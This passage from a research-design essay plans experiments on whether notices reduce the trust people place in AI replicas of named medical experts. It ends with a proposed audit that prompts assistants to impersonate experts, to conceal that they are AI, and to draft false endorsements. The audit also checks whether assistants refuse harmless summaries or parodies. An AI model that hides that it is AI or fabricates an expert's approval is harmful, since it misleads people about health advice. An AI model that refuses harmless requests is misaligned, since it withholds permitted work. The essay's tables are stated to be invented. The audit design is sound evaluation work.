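The researchers would calculate both separately for correct and wrong advice. Including "a cardiologist" would help them separate the effect of the profession from that of Dr. Varga herself. If 40% of participants followed wrong advice from the unnamed assistant, 46% from "a cardiologist" and 50% from Dr. Varga, the profession would account for 6 points of the 10-point transfer and Dr. Varga herself for 4.

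The next table gives invented results for the named expert and the unnamed assistant.

| Notice | Wrong advice: expert | Wrong advice: assistant | Transfer | Correct advice: expert | Correct advice: assistant | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 10 | 78% | 70% | 8 |
| AI label | 46% | 36% | 10 | 74% | 66% | 8 |
| Non-endorsement notice | 44% | 39% | 5 | 76% | 70% | 6 |

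In this example, the AI label has no effect on the transfer, but it makes people 4 points less likely to follow advice, whether correct or wrong. The differences alone don't show this drop, so the researchers should publish the reliance figures too. The non-endorsement notice does better, cutting the transfer by 5 points for wrong advice and 2 points for correct advice.

A notice about Dr. Varga's approval contains no information about salt, so it gives someone who can't judge the answers no reason to discount the wrong ones more than the right ones. It can help people tell good advice from bad only if it prompts them to think harder or look something up. The experiment should let them look things up, with a button that opens a reliable reference page for a few cents of their bonus. How often people press it would be a second measure of reliance.

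Even a selective notice can do more harm than good if wrong advice is rare. Suppose the expert's persona gives 1,000 people one answer each, and 100 of the answers are wrong. On the invented figures, the notice would stop 6 people from following wrong advice and 18 from following correct advice. It would be worth having only if the harm from following a wrong answer were more than three times the benefit of following a correct one. That might be the case for advice about taking aspirin daily, but is unlikely for advice about soup.

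### How many people the experiment needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. *V* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the groups in the comparison, where *p* is the proportion of people in each group who follow the advice.

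Detecting a fall in reliance from 50% to 45% between two groups requires an *n* of about 1,560 people in each group, since *V* is 0.25 + 0.2475. But a notice's effect on the transfer is a difference between two differences, so measuring it involves four groups, each of which adds random error. With reliance near 50% in all four, *V* is about 1, and detecting a 5-point effect takes about 3,140 people in each group, which raises the total from 3,120 people to 12,560.

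Wittenberg and colleagues had the same problem with their labels for misleading images. In their second experiment, with 4,356 participants, they independently varied what the label said about how the image was made and about whether it could mislead. For belief in the post's claims, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of mentioning AI was 0.14 standard deviations wide. The interval for the change in that effect when the label also warned that the image could mislead was about twice as wide, at 0.29. They could show that each part of the label reduced belief, but not whether the two parts interfered with each other. For the image's credibility, the corresponding interval for the change was about as wide, but the interference was large enough to detect. The two parts together reduced credibility by less than the sum of their separate effects.

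The proposed experiment would need about 56,500 people, with 3,140 for each of the 18 combinations. It would need far fewer if each participant kept the same source and notice throughout but answered eight questions, four with correct advice and four with wrong advice. There would then be only nine groups. Four answers from one person provide less information than four answers from different people, because some people follow advice more readily than others. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.2, each group would need about 1,260 people, or 11,300 in total. On the same assumption, this sample would also be large enough to detect a 5-point gap between a notice's effects on wrong and correct advice.

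Participants who knew that half of the advice was wrong might stop trusting all of it, so the researchers shouldn't reveal the right answers until the end. They should also use several experts and many questions. Wittenberg and colleagues used 14 posts in one experiment and 29 in the other, so a single odd example was less likely to skew the result. They also gave participants an unrelated task before asking about their beliefs. The researchers should do the same, since people rarely act on advice the moment they read it.

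The researchers should publish their main comparison in advance, because with so many combinations, anyone searching the results afterwards would almost certainly find one that seemed impressive. A sensible main comparison is the non-endorsement notice's effect on the transfer for wrong advice.

### When a notice appears to do nothing

The lack of a statistically significant effect doesn't show that the notice is useless if the experiment was too small to detect a useful effect. Suppose the notice appears to reduce the transfer by 1 point. With 150 people per group, the 95% confidence interval would run from a reduction of about 11 points to an increase of about 9, so the result would be consistent with the notice eliminating the transfer or nearly doubling it.

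To show that the effect was negligible, the researchers would need an equivalence test. They would first choose a margin, such as 5 points in either direction, and then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it. With 1,260 people per group, the interval for the same 1-point reduction would run from a reduction of 3.9 points to an increase of 1.9. The researchers could then rule out an effect of 5 points or more in either direction.

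Reaching such a conclusion takes slightly more people than detecting a 5-point effect. The experiment would need about 1,370 people per group to have an 80% chance of reaching it when the true effect is zero. A margin of 2.5 points would require four times as many.

The researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, and to choose it well they need some idea of how large the transfer is. If Dr. Varga's name adds only 4 points to reliance, no notice can remove 5, and passing the test would mean nothing. A pilot study should measure the transfer first. If it were close to zero, the larger experiment would have little to test, and the money would be better spent on testing cloned voices or video.

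### Delay, copying and trust in real experts

Research on the sleeper effect suggests that people may forget the notice sooner than the advice, which is a reason to question participants again about three weeks later. The follow-up would repeat the original questions, then ask who had supplied the answers and whether that person had approved them. If the notice had cut the transfer by 5 points on the first day but only 1 point after three weeks, a single notice would not be enough.

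This conflicts with the duty to correct wrong advice promptly. Researchers could add four questions that don't affect anyone's health, such as who invented the stethoscope, and leave only those answers uncorrected until the follow-up. Some participants won't come back. If 30% drop out, the researchers need to start with about 1,800 people per group to finish with 1,260.

A notice also has to reach people who see only a copy. The EU code has signatories embed a label in the content itself unless an app can display it on top, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A label that exists only in the app disappears when someone downloads the video. The code also treats text of fewer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, as generally too short for a reliable hidden watermark. The aspirin paragraph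 is well under that length, so someone could paste it into a family chat with neither a visible notice nor a watermark.

The researchers could test this in two stages. They would first put several hundred messages through common kinds of copying and editing: taking a screenshot, cropping it, copying the text, recording the screen, cutting a ten-second clip, and filming one phone with another. After each, they would record whether a person could still see or hear the notice and whether software could still find the hidden mark.

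In the second stage, the researchers would ask volunteers to pass the advice on to someone else in their own way, then show these copies to new participants. If the notice cut the transfer by 5 points among people who saw it but remained in only 40% of copies, it would cut the transfer by an average of 2 points among people who received copies. The researchers could also compare a notice above the answer with one built into the first sentence, such as "Dr. Varga hasn't reviewed this, but doctors generally advise". People may be more likely to copy the second kind, because they would have to edit the sentence to remove it.

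A notice might also make people distrust the real Dr. Varga, just as general warnings about deepfakes weakened the influence of genuine footage. To check, the researchers would end the session with one more question, this time with accurate advice that Dr. Varga had really written. Half of the participants would also see a notice confirming her approval, with a link to her hospital's website. If the earlier non-endorsement notices had made people less willing to follow genuine advice, this confirmation might restore their trust. The researchers would again need an equivalence test to show that real experts had lost little trust. Some participants should receive the final advice from a different expert, in case the distrust spreads beyond Dr. Varga.

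### A field trial on a platform

People scrolling on a phone may skip a disclosure that they would read in an experiment. A field trial could measure this, but it shouldn't use fraudulent videos. A platform that knows a video falsely shows a doctor selling pills should remove it, not assign half of its viewers to watch it without a warning.

A better subject is a health platform that offers authorised replicas of experts that compose their own answers. The platform would randomly give each user either a named expert's replica or an unnamed assistant. Both would run on the same model and disclose that they were AI. Before receiving an answer, half of the users in each group would also read that no doctor had reviewed it. For replicas, this notice would include the expert's name. The platform would then compare how many users in each of the four groups followed a harmless suggestion, such as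 booking a free blood pressure check, how many asked for a human, and how many returned the next month.

EU law limits which groups a test can compare. The AI Act exempts systems and outputs that exist solely for scientific research, and the European Commission gives the example of a study on whether people can tell AI from humans in conversation. On that reading, researchers could leave the notice off in the survey experiment. A platform serving real customers must show the AI notice, so it has to compare the required notice with the same notice plus an addition. It could also test whether repeating the notice helps or whether people stop reading it, a risk the Commission calls "banner blindness".

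The platform must not plant wrong answers, and those that occur naturally would be too rare to study easily. If 5% of answers were wrong, each of four groups would need about 62,800 users for 3,140 of them to receive a wrong answer. Doctors would have to check all 251,200 answers to find the wrong ones, which would take nearly 42,000 hours at ten minutes an answer. The field trial should therefore measure overall reliance and side effects, and the survey experiment should compare correct and wrong advice. Doctors should still check a random sample of the trial's answers each day so that the platform can contact users who received dangerous advice.

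Users may also share answers, so a notice shown to one may influence another. The platform could reduce this influence by assigning whole households or clinics to the same version, but it would then need more users.

### A repeatable audit of assistants

The experiments would show how people respond to notices, and an audit would show whether assistants provide them. Diep's audit and *RealityTest* checked whether models acknowledged being AI. A new audit could add questions about a named expert's approval.

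Auditors would write several hundred requests based on the six types in the Dr. Varga example, from summarising her views to drafting a product endorsement. They would use both invented experts and real ones who had agreed to take part. They would send each request to the assistant as the public gets it, then with an operator's instruction to play the expert, and then with an instruction to conceal that it is AI. Some conversations would include a direct question, such as "Did Dr. Varga approve this?", and others an indirect one, such as "Doctor, do you take this yourself?"

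For each conversation, the auditors would record five things:

- whether the assistant disclosed that it was AI
- whether it truthfully answered that the expert had not approved the advice
- whether it wrote a false endorsement that someone could publish
- whether its medical information was correct
- whether it refused something harmless, such as a summary or an obvious parody.

Without the last item, an assistant could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The scores should also be kept separate, because refusing parodies and writing fake testimonials are very different faults.

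The auditors would need about 350 conversations with each version of a model to detect an improvement from 60% to 70%. Each conversation should use a different request, because repeating one request 350 times would show only how the model handles that request. The auditors should record the model's version, its settings and the date, and repeat the audit after every major release. They should publish the scoring rules and some of the requests but keep the rest secret, so that a company can't train its model to pass. Another AI model could do the first round of scoring if people checked a random sample and published how often they disagreed with it.

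In the EU, a poor score on the first item might also be evidence of a breach, because a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. A poor score on the second would not be evidence of a breach of any specific duty in Article 50, although a misleading answer could still violate consumer law.

### Consent and debriefing

Participants can't give fully informed consent to an experiment that depends on their not knowing who wrote the advice. They can, however, agree to take part in a study of health information knowing that the researchers will withhold some details until the end. Warning them that some sources might be fake would be more honest, but the warning would itself act as a disclosure notice and spoil the comparison. Researchers should get an ethics committee's approval for this concealment and let participants withdraw their answers once they learn about it.

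Before leaving the session, each participant should learn which health answers were wrong, why, and what the correct answers are. The correction would be more convincing as a short video in which the real expert explains that she never gave the advice. A few questions at the end would show whether participants had understood, and anyone who still believed a wrong answer would get more explanation. Those who agreed to the three-week follow-up would receive the remaining corrections then, or by email if they didn't return.

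Everyone in the field trial would receive at least the information the law requires, so there would be less to reveal. The platform should still announce that it is testing notices, let users opt out, and publish the results.

The imitated experts also need protection. Each should sign an agreement that covers only this study, names the subjects the imitation may discuss, and lets her withdraw at any time. The researchers should prevent participants from downloading the material, as far as they can, and delete any voice model afterwards. They should recruit the expert's readers rather than her patients, who might apply what they read to their own treatment. A few weeks later, they should check whether participants trust her less than before, and they should pay for a public correction if any of the wrong answers spread outside the study.

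An expert would naturally want to approve every script in advance, but that would ruin the experiment, because the notice saying she did not review or approve the answer would then be false. A panel of pharmacists could check the scripts instead, which would also keep the "no doctor" version of the notice true. The expert would set the limits beforehand and read everything after the study.

Experts who agree to all this may be unusually relaxed about imitation or unusually keen to see it exposed. That shouldn't matter much, because the experiment measures the audience's reactions, but it would matter if the only volunteers were little-known doctors whose names added no credibility to the advice. The experiment should exclude dead experts such as Zhang Xuefeng, because even if his family gave permission to use his name, he couldn't record the correction.
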